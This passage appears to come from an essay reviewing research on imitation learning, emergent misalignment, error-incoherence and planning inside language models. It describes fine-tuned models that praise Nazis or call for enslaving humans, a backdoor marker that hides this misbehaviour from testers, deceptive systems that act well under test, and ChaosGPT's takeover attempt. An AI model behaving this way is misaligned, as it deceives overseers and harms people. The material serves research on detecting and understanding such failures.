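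*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows that behavioural cloning can keep a systematic bias however much data of the original kind it gets. The paper studies demonstrators who act on something the imitator can't see directly. For example, an expert driver feels how slippery the road is, while the imitator gets only a noisy sensor reading. If engineers later install the imitator in a car whose sensor is calibrated differently, it will misread the road in the same way every time. More recordings from the first car only teach it the old calibration more exactly. The bias can remain even if the engineer leaves the sensor out. Bo and Ghassami's alternative estimates what the expert would most often do in a given visible situation, averaged over the hidden conditions. On partly simulated hospital records, it performed better under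 such changes than ordinary cloning.

### Harm without adaptation

A fixed bias can do serious damage. A car that never starts braking may kill someone, and every car running the same model would fail in the same way. Repeated errors also build up, as when a faulty sensor leads a hospital system to give each patient slightly too much of a drug. An attacker who found the cue could set off the error on purpose.

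An error that comes from a fixed bias does not adapt to obstacles. The robot that reached for the missing bottle made movements that fitted together within a run, but it didn't go to the bottle when the bottle was a short distance away. A robot with the goal of getting the bottle would have looked for it. People can therefore contain a fixed bias with a fixed barrier, such as a separate braking system that reacts to pedestrians, because the imitator will not look for a way past it.

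The contrast is less sharp when the demonstrations include recoveries. If the recorded people often tried the back door after finding the front door locked, an imitator may do the same without any goal of its own. A better test is an obstacle that requires a response nobody demonstrated. The robot models in *LIBERO-PRO* failed even an easy version of this test. They could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on when given either task alone, but they consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction. This is evidence against planning in those models, but much weaker evidence about language models, which learn from far more varied recordings.

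### A predictor of many authors

A model trained on the writing of millions of people has to predict the words of scientists, teenagers, swindlers and villains in novels. The likely next sentence depends on who is writing, so the model has to infer the kind of author from the text so far. An unusual input may change that inference, and the model then continues the text as a different kind of author would.

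Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the author being malicious, then reads three sentences that are each ten times as probable from a malicious author as from anyone else. The odds that the author is malicious rise from 1:999 to about even, and three more such sentences raise them to about 1,000:1. The model's own sentences become part of its input, so once it has written a few malicious lines, they also count as evidence about the author, and the malicious character tends to persist.

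A persistent character can be the shared cause of many errors and push them all in one direction. It can also adapt to obstacles, because the people it resembles do. The harbour imitator copied one manager's planning but not its time limit. A text model that changes character may have learned everyone's planning correctly but be following the wrong person's. It need not have one lasting goal behind all its behaviour, as a hidden optimizer would, because a different input could bring out a different character.

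### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for changes of character comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, on 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers removed examples with comments or names that gave the flaw away, and none of the examples discussed ethics or AI.

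They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored person might try. Some answers said AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi leaders. Another language model graded the answers, and the team left out those it judged incoherent. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in this way. On a broader set of questions, fixed in advance, about 6% were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions.

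Several comparisons narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce them.
- In another set of examples, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These models also gave almost no misaligned answers. The flawed code therefore mattered less than what it implied about the assistant who supplied it.
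- The team fine-tuned other models to comply with harmful requests. These models obeyed such requests far more often than the insecure-code models did, but they rarely volunteered hostile views. The insecure-code models had not simply lost their habit of refusing.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code when the user's message included a particular marker and secure code otherwise. On the eight questions, the model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent, so it would have looked ordinary to a tester who didn't know the marker.

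The insecure-code model was also inconsistent. When asked the same question repeatedly, it sometimes gave a hostile answer and sometimes a helpful one, and the rate of hostile answers varied by question. Suppose a tester scores each hostile answer as 1 and each harmless one as 0. If 20% of the answers are hostile, the average squared error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias squared and 0.16 is variance. The error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, which looks like mostly noise, even though every hostile answer may come from the same character.

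For a long task, it matters whether the character lasts. Each of the eight questions called for a single answer, so we can't tell from the 20% figure whether the character changes from one answer to the next or persists through a whole conversation.

The experiment is only partly about imitation, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o with RL before the fine-tuning, which was pure imitation of written examples. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, which suggests that earlier RL is not necessary. The experiment is even less directly about errors in unfamiliar situations. Fine-tuning altered the models, and the marker had appeared in their training data, so the results don't show that an unfamiliar input alone would change an unaltered model's character. The harmful outputs were also mostly opinions and advice, with no long plan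 behind them.

### Persona features and persona selection

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They split the model's activity into many features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Fine-tuning on bad examples had strengthened several of these features. They named the most important one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary training text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

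The team then changed the feature directly. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them, which shows that the feature helps cause the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored ordinary answers. The team also produced emergent misalignment with RL, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers, so the effect is not limited to imitation.

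*The persona selection model* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too, whereas someone who writes the same code for a security class probably isn't. The account therefore explains why the classroom examples had so little effect.

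It leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the characters explain. At one extreme, the underlying network only runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant to serve them, which would make it the hidden optimizer again. The persona feature is consistent with both, because a network with hidden aims would also need some way to represent the characters it plays.

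### Branwen's story and the human author

Gwern Branwen imagined an extreme change of character in his short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). An AI system reads text about dangerous AI, concludes that it may be the superintelligence in such stories, and acts the part. Cohen and Hutter note that Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. They restate it as an argument about imitators of human text. The imitator comes to treat its recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story as it expects it to go, which ends in human extinction.

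They first object that the imitator has no reason to adopt this reading by default. Its training text came from people on Earth, which explains the text better than a story about a superintelligence does. They accept that a user could deliberately cause this reading. In 2023, a user did something similar with ChaosGPT, a program that ran on GPT-4 with instructions to destroy humanity. It searched the web for information about weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but did no damage.

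Cohen and Hutter's main reply is that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the story can describe the takeover only in general terms. The plan succeeds in the story because the author decides that it does. Typing such a story into a document connected to the internet wouldn't affect the real world, and Cohen and Hutter expect the same if an imitator of that author typed it.

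The first objection is weaker than it was. Chatbots now routinely receive instructions saying that they are AI systems, so the author whose text they continue is already an AI character. The insecure-code models also wrote about AI ruling over people when no story prompted them to. But an assistant that sometimes expresses such opinions is still far from one that consistently acts out a takeover.

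Language models now outperform most people at many tasks, including mathematics and programming, which challenges the main reply but does not by itself refute it. A good imitator of a novelist reproduces the novelist's ignorance of computer security, even if it has learned a lot about the subject from other writers. If the novelist would write that the machine "slipped past the firewall", that sentence is the most probable continuation, and it does nothing when run as code.

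The form of the text can remove this protection. If the input is a record of commands and a computer's responses, the next line is another command, and its most likely author is someone who knows how to use the system. The character then needs only a reasonable next step, not a complete plan for taking over the world, and the computer's response informs the step after that. A predictor might also do better than any single author by combining what many of them knew, if the text implied an author with knowledge that broad.

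RL weakens the reply further. Current models get much of their skill from RL, so if such a model changed character, the new character could have abilities that no human author has.

The reply applies only to plans beyond human ability, even for pure imitators. People have committed fraud, blackmail and sabotage, and left accurate accounts of how they did it. An imitator that acted as a competent fraudster would need no more skill than the fraudsters in its training data.

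## Whether a model's errors repeat or vary between attempts

An experimenter can give a model the same task many times and see whether it makes the same error each time. A fixed bias should produce the same error on every attempt, and so should a copied planner with the wrong goal, like the harbour imitator that always locks out the port authority. Independent slips should vary between attempts. A model that only sometimes takes on a hostile character should also give varied results, even if each hostile run is well organised.

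Hägele and colleagues ran this kind of test on several language models and on small networks they trained themselves, and presented the work as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### How the score works

Since error = bias² + variance, the team can add up each part over a whole set of questions and calculate

error-incoherence = total variance over all questions ÷ total error over all questions.

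For a multiple-choice question with four options, one can write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. An attempt's error is the squared distance between its list and the correct answer's list. This is 0 if the attempt is right and 2 if it is wrong.

Suppose the right answer is A, and in 30 attempts a model picks A 12 times, B 12 times, and C and D three times each. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Bias squared is the squared distance from this average to the right answer, or 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.54. Variance is the average squared distance from the individual attempts to the average answer, or 0.66. The total error is 1.2, so the error-incoherence is 0.66/1.2, or 0.55.

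| Answers in 30 attempts (A is right) | Bias squared | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 12, B 12, C 3, D 3 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| A 12, B 18 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| B 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A 27, B 3 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the model makes the same mistake every time it makes one, but its error-incoherence is still 0.9, because the measure also counts switching between right and wrong answers as variance. When all the errors on a question are identical, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers. A cargo ship that stole its cargo by the same method on one voyage in a thousand would score 0.999. A high score can therefore mean that a model's errors differ from one another, or that they are rare.

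For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues base their main results on a version of the score that uses KL divergence instead of squared distance. It takes a geometric average of the model's probabilities, after replacing zeros with a tiny number so that no error is infinite. For the first row of the table, it gives about 0.96 instead of 0.55. They found the same trends with both versions, but the level of the score depends so much on the formula that only comparisons within one version are informative.

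### Models, tasks and sampling

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. These models were current when the team did the work in the summer of 2025, but all now have stronger successors. They are reasoning models, which first learned to imitate text and then learned through RL to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so their errors are only indirect evidence about pure imitators.

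The tasks came from four collections:

- GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The team used 5,700 of its questions.
- SWE-bench asks a model to fix reported faults in real software. The team used 500 tasks, and unit tests (small programs that check the code) decided whether each fix worked.
- A set of safety questionnaires asks models about matters such as being shut down or having their training goals changed.

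Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the team drew ten random sets of worked examples for the prompt and ran each model three times with each set. The team also asked Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models for a probability for each option, so that their answers could show uncertainty instead of a single guess.

To check whether 30 attempts were enough, the team ran o3-mini 100 times on each GPQA question. The averages over all questions stabilized at around 30 attempts, but the figures for some individual questions kept changing because further attempts turned up rare answers. An error that a model makes once in a thousand attempts has only a 3% chance of appearing in 30.

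On SWE-bench, the team scored each unit test in each run as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For any single test, the error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate, so a test that passes in 24 of 30 runs scores 0.8. Two runs that fail the test for unrelated reasons count as the same error, so the score does not show what was wrong with the code.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

The team's most consistent finding is that errors vary more when models reason for longer or take more actions. They sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, split them into equal-sized groups, and computed the score for each group. On GPQA, the score rose with length for every model. Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost identical scores, even though the larger ones gave more right answers. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest score on short tasks and the steepest rise, while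 o4-mini started higher and rose less.

One explanation is that models reason for longer on harder questions, which led a commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* to call the finding trivially obvious. Harder tasks cause more mistakes, but there is no reason to expect a model to pursue a wrong goal more often on them, so variance should account for a larger share of the error.

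The team had partly anticipated this objection with a comparison that held difficulty constant. They split a model's attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less, and split its attempts at each SWE-bench task by the number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

This rules out differences in question difficulty as the whole explanation, but it does not show that long reasoning causes varied errors. A model that is unsure may both write more and reach different answers on different attempts. Long reasoning may also make more of the options seem plausible than short reasoning does, which would be a property of the question rather than of the model.

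Another result is evidence against reasoning length itself making errors vary. When the team gave models a larger reasoning budget, which lets them reason for longer on every question, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The team suggests that models with larger budgets are better at backtracking and correcting themselves. To check for this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning. They found no clear relation between this count and error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU, errors tended to vary more when Qwen3 used the word more often.

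A model's errors can also vary between runs and still be closely connected within each run. As Hägele and colleagues report, Feng and co-authors found in 2025 that a failed line of reasoning biases the steps that follow it, and that removing failed lines improves accuracy. If a model makes a different mistake on each attempt, and that mistake affects everything after it, the final answers will vary widely even though the errors within any one run have a common origin.

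The safety questionnaires gave noisier results. For the multiple-choice version, the team plotted only the question sets that showed noticeable trends, and in those the score rose with reasoning length. For the free-text version, they used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how widely the 30 lists were spread. The spread generally grew with reasoning length, but the questions had no right answer, so there was no bias to compare it with.

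In one example, Sonnet 4 was asked repeatedly about being disconnected and switched between the two options on almost every attempt. The team picked this example because it was among the most variable. The switching is some evidence that the model had no settled preference about disconnection, or at least none that it stated consistently. However, a questionnaire only records what a model writes about itself, and the model might act differently.

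### Model size

The team compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, and error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the team calls this last trend noisy.

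Error-incoherence can rise with model size even when larger models behave less erratically. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, and a model ten times larger has 0.25 and 0.5. Both kinds of error are smaller in the larger model, and the total falls from 2 to 0.75. Error-incoherence still rises from 0.5 to 0.67, because variance makes up a larger share of the total.

Mistakes in the answer key might also contribute to the trend on easy questions. The team's calculations assume there are none. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that always gives the right answer will appear to make the same error every time. As models get better at easy questions, their real errors disappear but these apparent ones remain, which would lower the error-incoherence.

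The team repeated the test with Gemma 3 and Llama 3, two model families without built-in reasoning, and prompted the models to reason step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, the score tended to rise with model size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. The paper does not separate the effects of imitation and later training in either family. Across the Qwen3 models, the length of reasoning predicted the score much better than size did.

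The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract states that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls this emphasis selective, because in most of the experiments larger models were about as coherent as smaller ones or more so. Even for Gemma 3, incoherence fell with model size on four of the five groups of questions.

In a point-by-point reply to the post, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He sees a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of the three kinds of evidence, his 2023 opinion survey and the small networks, and mixed results in the language models. But the language models are the only ones whose errors were measured on ordinary tasks, so their mixed results should count most. He concludes from them only that greater intelligence does not reliably make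 errors more consistent, which the evidence supports.

### Small networks that copy an optimizer

The small networks are the most direct evidence about imitation, because they learned by imitation alone. Their demonstrator was an optimizer, a short hand-written program that looks for the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The height of the bowl at a position x is

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

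where b is the lowest point and the matrix A determines how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. The sharpest curve is 50 times as strong as the gentlest, which makes the bowl a long, narrow valley. At every step, the program moves a distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent.

The team recorded 20,000 runs of this program, each 4,096 steps long and starting from a random point around the lowest point. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the program's next step from its current position. Positions and steps were written as strings of digits, and the networks predicted each step one digit or sign at a time, much as a language model predicts text. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and the largest was thousands of times smaller than the largest Qwen3 model.

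After training, each network started from 4,096 positions and took 2,048 steps from each. It moved according to its own prediction, and after every step it received its new position as the next input. The team measured how far the final positions were from the lowest point.

Larger networks predicted the recorded steps better and followed the program's path for longer. Smaller ones eventually left the path and got stuck. In every network, the share of error due to variance rose as a run went on. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

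If advanced imitators learn in the same order, this result supports the optimists. Krueger worried that a network might learn to plan competently before it learned the limits of human goals. These networks seem to have done the opposite, learning roughly the right goals but not how to pursue them reliably. A commenter who defended the paper also read the result as evidence that models learn the right goals first, but was unsure how strong that evidence is.

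However, the experiment gave the networks no chance to learn a wrong goal that fitted the data, because every recorded run heads for the same lowest point. The harbour manager's records, by contrast, fitted both a three-year and a twenty-year planner, and that ambiguity created the danger. The experiment shows how quickly an imitator learns a goal that is obvious from its data, but not which goal it learns when the data fit several.

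The networks may not contain planners either. Hägele and colleagues compare the training to building a mesa-optimizer, but the program's next step depends only on its current position, so a network can learn which way to move from each part of the bowl without comparing possible moves or representing the bowl's height. Its runs would still move toward the lowest point, as a ball rolling downhill does.

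The variance in this experiment also has a different source than in the tests of language models. The team had the networks always output the most probable digit, so a network that starts twice from the same position takes the same path both times. The variance must come from differences between starting positions. A network could repeat each of its errors perfectly and still get a high score if its errors from different starting positions pointed in different directions.

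Even the demonstrator would probably get a high score. In a one-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at 0, the program starting at 1.002 takes 200 steps of 0.005 to reach 0.002. Its next step carries it past the lowest point to −0.003, and because its steps never get shorter, it then alternates between those two points forever. Starting at −1.002, it ends up alternating between −0.002 and 0.003.

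After 2,048 steps, the two runs end at 0.002 and −0.002. Their average is 0, so the bias is zero and all the remaining error is variance. Likewise, in four dimensions, if the starting positions are spread evenly around the lowest point, a perfect copy of the program will have an error-incoherence of 1. A network that never moves will too, because its final positions are its starting positions.

Part of the larger networks' rising score may therefore come from copying the program more exactly. If their variance is still far above the program's own, this doesn't explain the whole result, and the networks really are unreliable. We can't tell the two explanations apart from error-incoherence alone.

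*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a different objection, that the smaller networks' bias comes from a lack of ability. They miss the lowest point because they get stuck, not because they are aiming for a different one. The post concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the result about superintelligent systems with goals of their own.

Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what distinction the post was making, since a lack of ability can cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. He also said that relationships between size and loss in toy systems often extend to much larger models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. But that record is for total loss. It gives less reason to expect that a split between bias and variance, measured in networks that copy one simple program, will hold for systems that do other things. The cause of a bias also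 matters for safety, because a system that is merely stuck will not look for a way around an obstacle.

### What a high score says about goals

In the post's best-known example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is 0.999999999, even though it hardly ever makes a serious error. The post uses this example to question why such a score should reassure anyone that the model will not pursue a harmful goal.

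Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would put people in a much better position. If it pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would differ between copies of the model and change over time. He made an exception for harmful goals that training had directly rewarded.

The claim about copies is reasonable when a model's errors actually differ, but a model with rare, identical errors also scores close to 1. The claim about time is harder to support. It relies on the finding that the score rises with the length of a run, but the score compares only the results of separate runs, so it cannot show whether a model changed its goal partway through one.

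The post also objects that the paper assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well while people test them. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system fits the framework easily, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people do not want, and this would appear as bias.

This is true of a system that has begun to act on its goal. Repeated tests of the malign hypothesis about the ship's pilot would show the same error every time, as long as the ship was carrying gold. On any other voyage, the hypothesis predicts the pilot perfectly and adds nothing to the bias. If the testers never include gold, the score will depend only on the imitator's ordinary mistakes, so a high score will not be evidence for or against a hidden goal.

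A commenter offered a better argument for taking the score seriously. A very capable model with the wrong goal would find the best way to reach that goal and normally take it on every attempt, so its failures would be consistent. Its failures could vary if it picked a random goal at the start of each attempt, but the commenter thought this would be unstable, because a model whose goal could change between attempts could also have its goal change during one, and would then achieve very little. High variance is therefore some evidence against a capable planner with the wrong goal.

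The argument works well against a planner with a single fixed goal, such as the harbour imitator. It works less well for language models that can change character, because a model could keep one character and its goals throughout an attempt, then take on another with very different goals in the next.

Variation can also be part of competent behaviour. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random. In rock, paper, scissors, a perfect player picks each move at random with equal probability, so no opponent can predict the next one. This player's behaviour would look like almost pure noise if scored by its moves, but not if scored by its winnings.

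Another criticism is that the score combines failures with different causes. During a long task, a model may lose track of an instruction it read at the beginning. It may fail to look for information it needs, such as whether a file it is about to delete has a backup. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose a harmful action because its training gave it the wrong priorities.

An experimenter could separate these causes by intervening just before the harmful action. If repeating the original instruction prevents the error, the model had probably lost track of that instruction. If prompting the model to investigate prevents the error, the model had failed to look. Errors that persist despite both interventions are more likely to reflect what the model is trying to do. The critic who proposed these tests expects most failures to come from lost instructions, especially in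 long runs, but has no data on this. If the critic is right, error-incoherence rises with length mainly because of poor memory, and better memory could remove that rise without changing the model's aims.

### The revised claims

In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper wrote that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

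Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post. The paper's appendices use the term "error-incoherence". An earlier version of the post had the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". In the revised version, they write only that scale does not imply more coherent errors, and they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They call the finding about long tasks their most robust one.

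They still regard the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals the models weren't trained to pursue. Tech Policy Press's *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* takes the measurements seriously but rejects the paper's conclusion about governance. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures* adopts the narrower meaning of the score and proposes a way to evaluate how reliably models carry out long tasks, but makes no claim about deception or goals.

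The team advises worrying relatively more about training for the wrong thing. They divide bias into the average gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. As models improve, the first gap should shrink along with the variance, but the second will remain if the designers chose the objective badly. In RL, this can happen when a system earns reward in ways its designers did not foresee. For a pure imitator, the equivalent is a flaw in the recordings, such as the errors in the ship's logs caused by the badly adjusted compass, and a better imitator will reproduce that flaw more faithfully.

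### Averaging attempts and comparing models

Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question and averaged the model's probabilities over groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

In the first row of the multiple-choice table, averaging over 32 attempts would reduce the variance from 0.66 to about 0.02 and leave the bias squared at 0.54. The total error would fall by more than half, and the error-incoherence would drop from 0.55 to about 0.04, so almost all of the remaining error would be systematic. The team notes that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it cannot undo one action to try another. But they expect other forms of error correction to have a similar effect. Developers who make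 their systems more reliable in this way will also make the remaining errors more consistent.

Averaging across different models would also remove bias if each model had its own, but other research suggests that models often share biases. According to Hägele and colleagues, Kim and co-authors found in 2025 that larger language models tend to make more strongly correlated errors, even when they have different architectures and come from different companies. Goel and co-authors found in the same year that such similarity weakens oversight when one model evaluates another.

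These findings are compatible with the evidence that a single model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose two models both behave like the one in the first row of the table. Each picks the right answer, A, 40% of the time and the tempting wrong answer, B, 40% of the time, with C and D at 10% each. More than half of each model's error is variance. Yet when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time, because both favor B. If they chose evenly among the wrong answers, they would agree only a third of the time.

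Different models may also find the same questions hard. Hägele and colleagues found that when one model reasons for a long time about a question, other models tend to as well, even models from different companies. Two models can therefore fail on the same questions without always failing in the same way.

Shared preferences make it harder to use one model to check another. A second model that approves an answer whenever its own attempt agrees would approve 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would approve only 20%. Averaging many answers from the second model would give a steadier verdict, but the average would still favour B as much as A.

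## Whether trained predictors plan, and whether the planning survives unfamiliar inputs

Comparing a model's repeated answers shows whether they agree but not how the model arrived at them. To test whether a model plans, researchers look inside the network for activity that represents output it hasn't yet produced, then change that activity. If the model was planning, both the later output and the steps leading up to it should change.

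*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two effects that a language model's internal representation of a later word must have. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that fit the later one. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" rather than "a" if it will then write "accountant". Reading a future word from a model's activity is not enough to show planning, because even the future output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is perfectly predictable, and that program does not plan.

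### Writing towards a word

Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning because the first line determines the sound that ends the second, but not the words before it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used them in *What's the plan?* to test 23 open language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at a single token of a new first line. Gemma 2 9B had originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they used this method to steer it towards the sound "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

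To test whether the earlier words in the second line led up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without a first line to rhyme with. Lines written while the team pushed the models toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

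The base versions of these models showed some signs of planning, though weaker ones than the versions with further training, and they rhymed less well. Imitating text is therefore enough to produce a little planning, and later training, which often includes RL, seems to strengthen it.

Maar and colleagues followed up a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished chatbot whose training went beyond imitation. In that study, Lindsey and colleagues (2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*) split the model's activity into millions of features and traced which ones led to a given word. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like", because a comparison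 is one way to bring a rabbit into a line about hunger.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model restructured the line to end in "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems it studied. Either the method missed some plans or the model did not always make one.

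### How much planning the smaller models do

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why it matters to change a model's activity as well as read it. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity. In the largest models of three families, with up to 70 billion parameters, the classifiers did much better at the line break than at later positions in the line. Ma and Rui then copied the line-break activity from a run on one poem into a run on another poem with a different rhyme, a method called activation patching. In Gemma 3 27B, the second poem took on the first one's rhyme in up to 63% of runs. In every other model, the copied activity had almost no effect, even though it contained information about the rhyme.

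Those other models read the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they needed it. Gemma 3 27B moved this information to the line break partway through its layers and used it from there. Maar and colleagues could steer both the base and the further-trained version of Gemma 3 27B at the line break, so the model does not need RL to work this way.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a plan at the line break in four base models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and did not find one. When he injected a word's features there, the word usually became the first word of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged. When he replaced all of a model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the other rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin presents these findings as limiting how widely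 the Claude result applies, not as refuting it. They are also compatible with the results from Maar and colleagues, who changed the rhyme in small models by intervening on the last word of the first line.

The studies disagree about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards new rhymes and succeeded about 40% of the time with the larger ones. But a steered model given the beginning of a line written for the new rhyme was no more likely to complete that rhyme than one given the beginning of the original line. They conclude that even the largest model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, seldom plans far ahead. Their test kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could hide a modest contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test is better at detecting such a contribution.

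Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over two words. The 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" before words such as "accountant", while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the "accountant" features made the larger models less likely to write "an", and amplifying them fivefold corrected many failures. These were finished models rather than base models, but Maar and colleagues could also change the article in all 23 of their models by steering towards a different noun.

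Training on text may only weakly encourage a model to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during training, the next input still contains the "an" that the human wrote, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL on a model's own output may encourage planning more, because the model then faces the consequences of planning poorly. If so, the planning found in finished chatbots is probably more than imitation alone would produce.

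### Copying a chess program that searches

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, provides stronger evidence of planning. The program normally uses a search routine to explore many possible continuations, with a neural network suggesting which moves to consider. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network takes a board position and assigns each legal move a probability in one pass through its 15 layers.

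Although the overall system improved by playing against itself, which is a form of RL, the network they studied learned to choose moves by matching the choices of searches run with an earlier network. It is therefore an unusual imitator, because its demonstrator is a planning program.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. The network represents each square of the board separately. If it looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on its activity at the square where the rook will give checkmate, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

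To test this, the team changed a small detail of each position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the best move changed. They then copied the network's activity on the altered position, one square at a time, into its run on the original. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the unrelated squares in each puzzle.

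The team also found a connection that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such connections, often did more damage than removing the other 4,095 in the same component. A simple classifier could identify the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

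This next move is the third half-move, counting each player's turn separately. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though its look-ahead behavior varied greatly with the position.

These results support one step of Krueger's argument, that an imitator of a planner may learn to plan. Chess is a favourable case for his claim, because the demonstrator searched before every move and players who don't look ahead often choose bad moves. Planning is less regularly evident in human writing than in this demonstrator's moves.

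### Optimization inside a prediction

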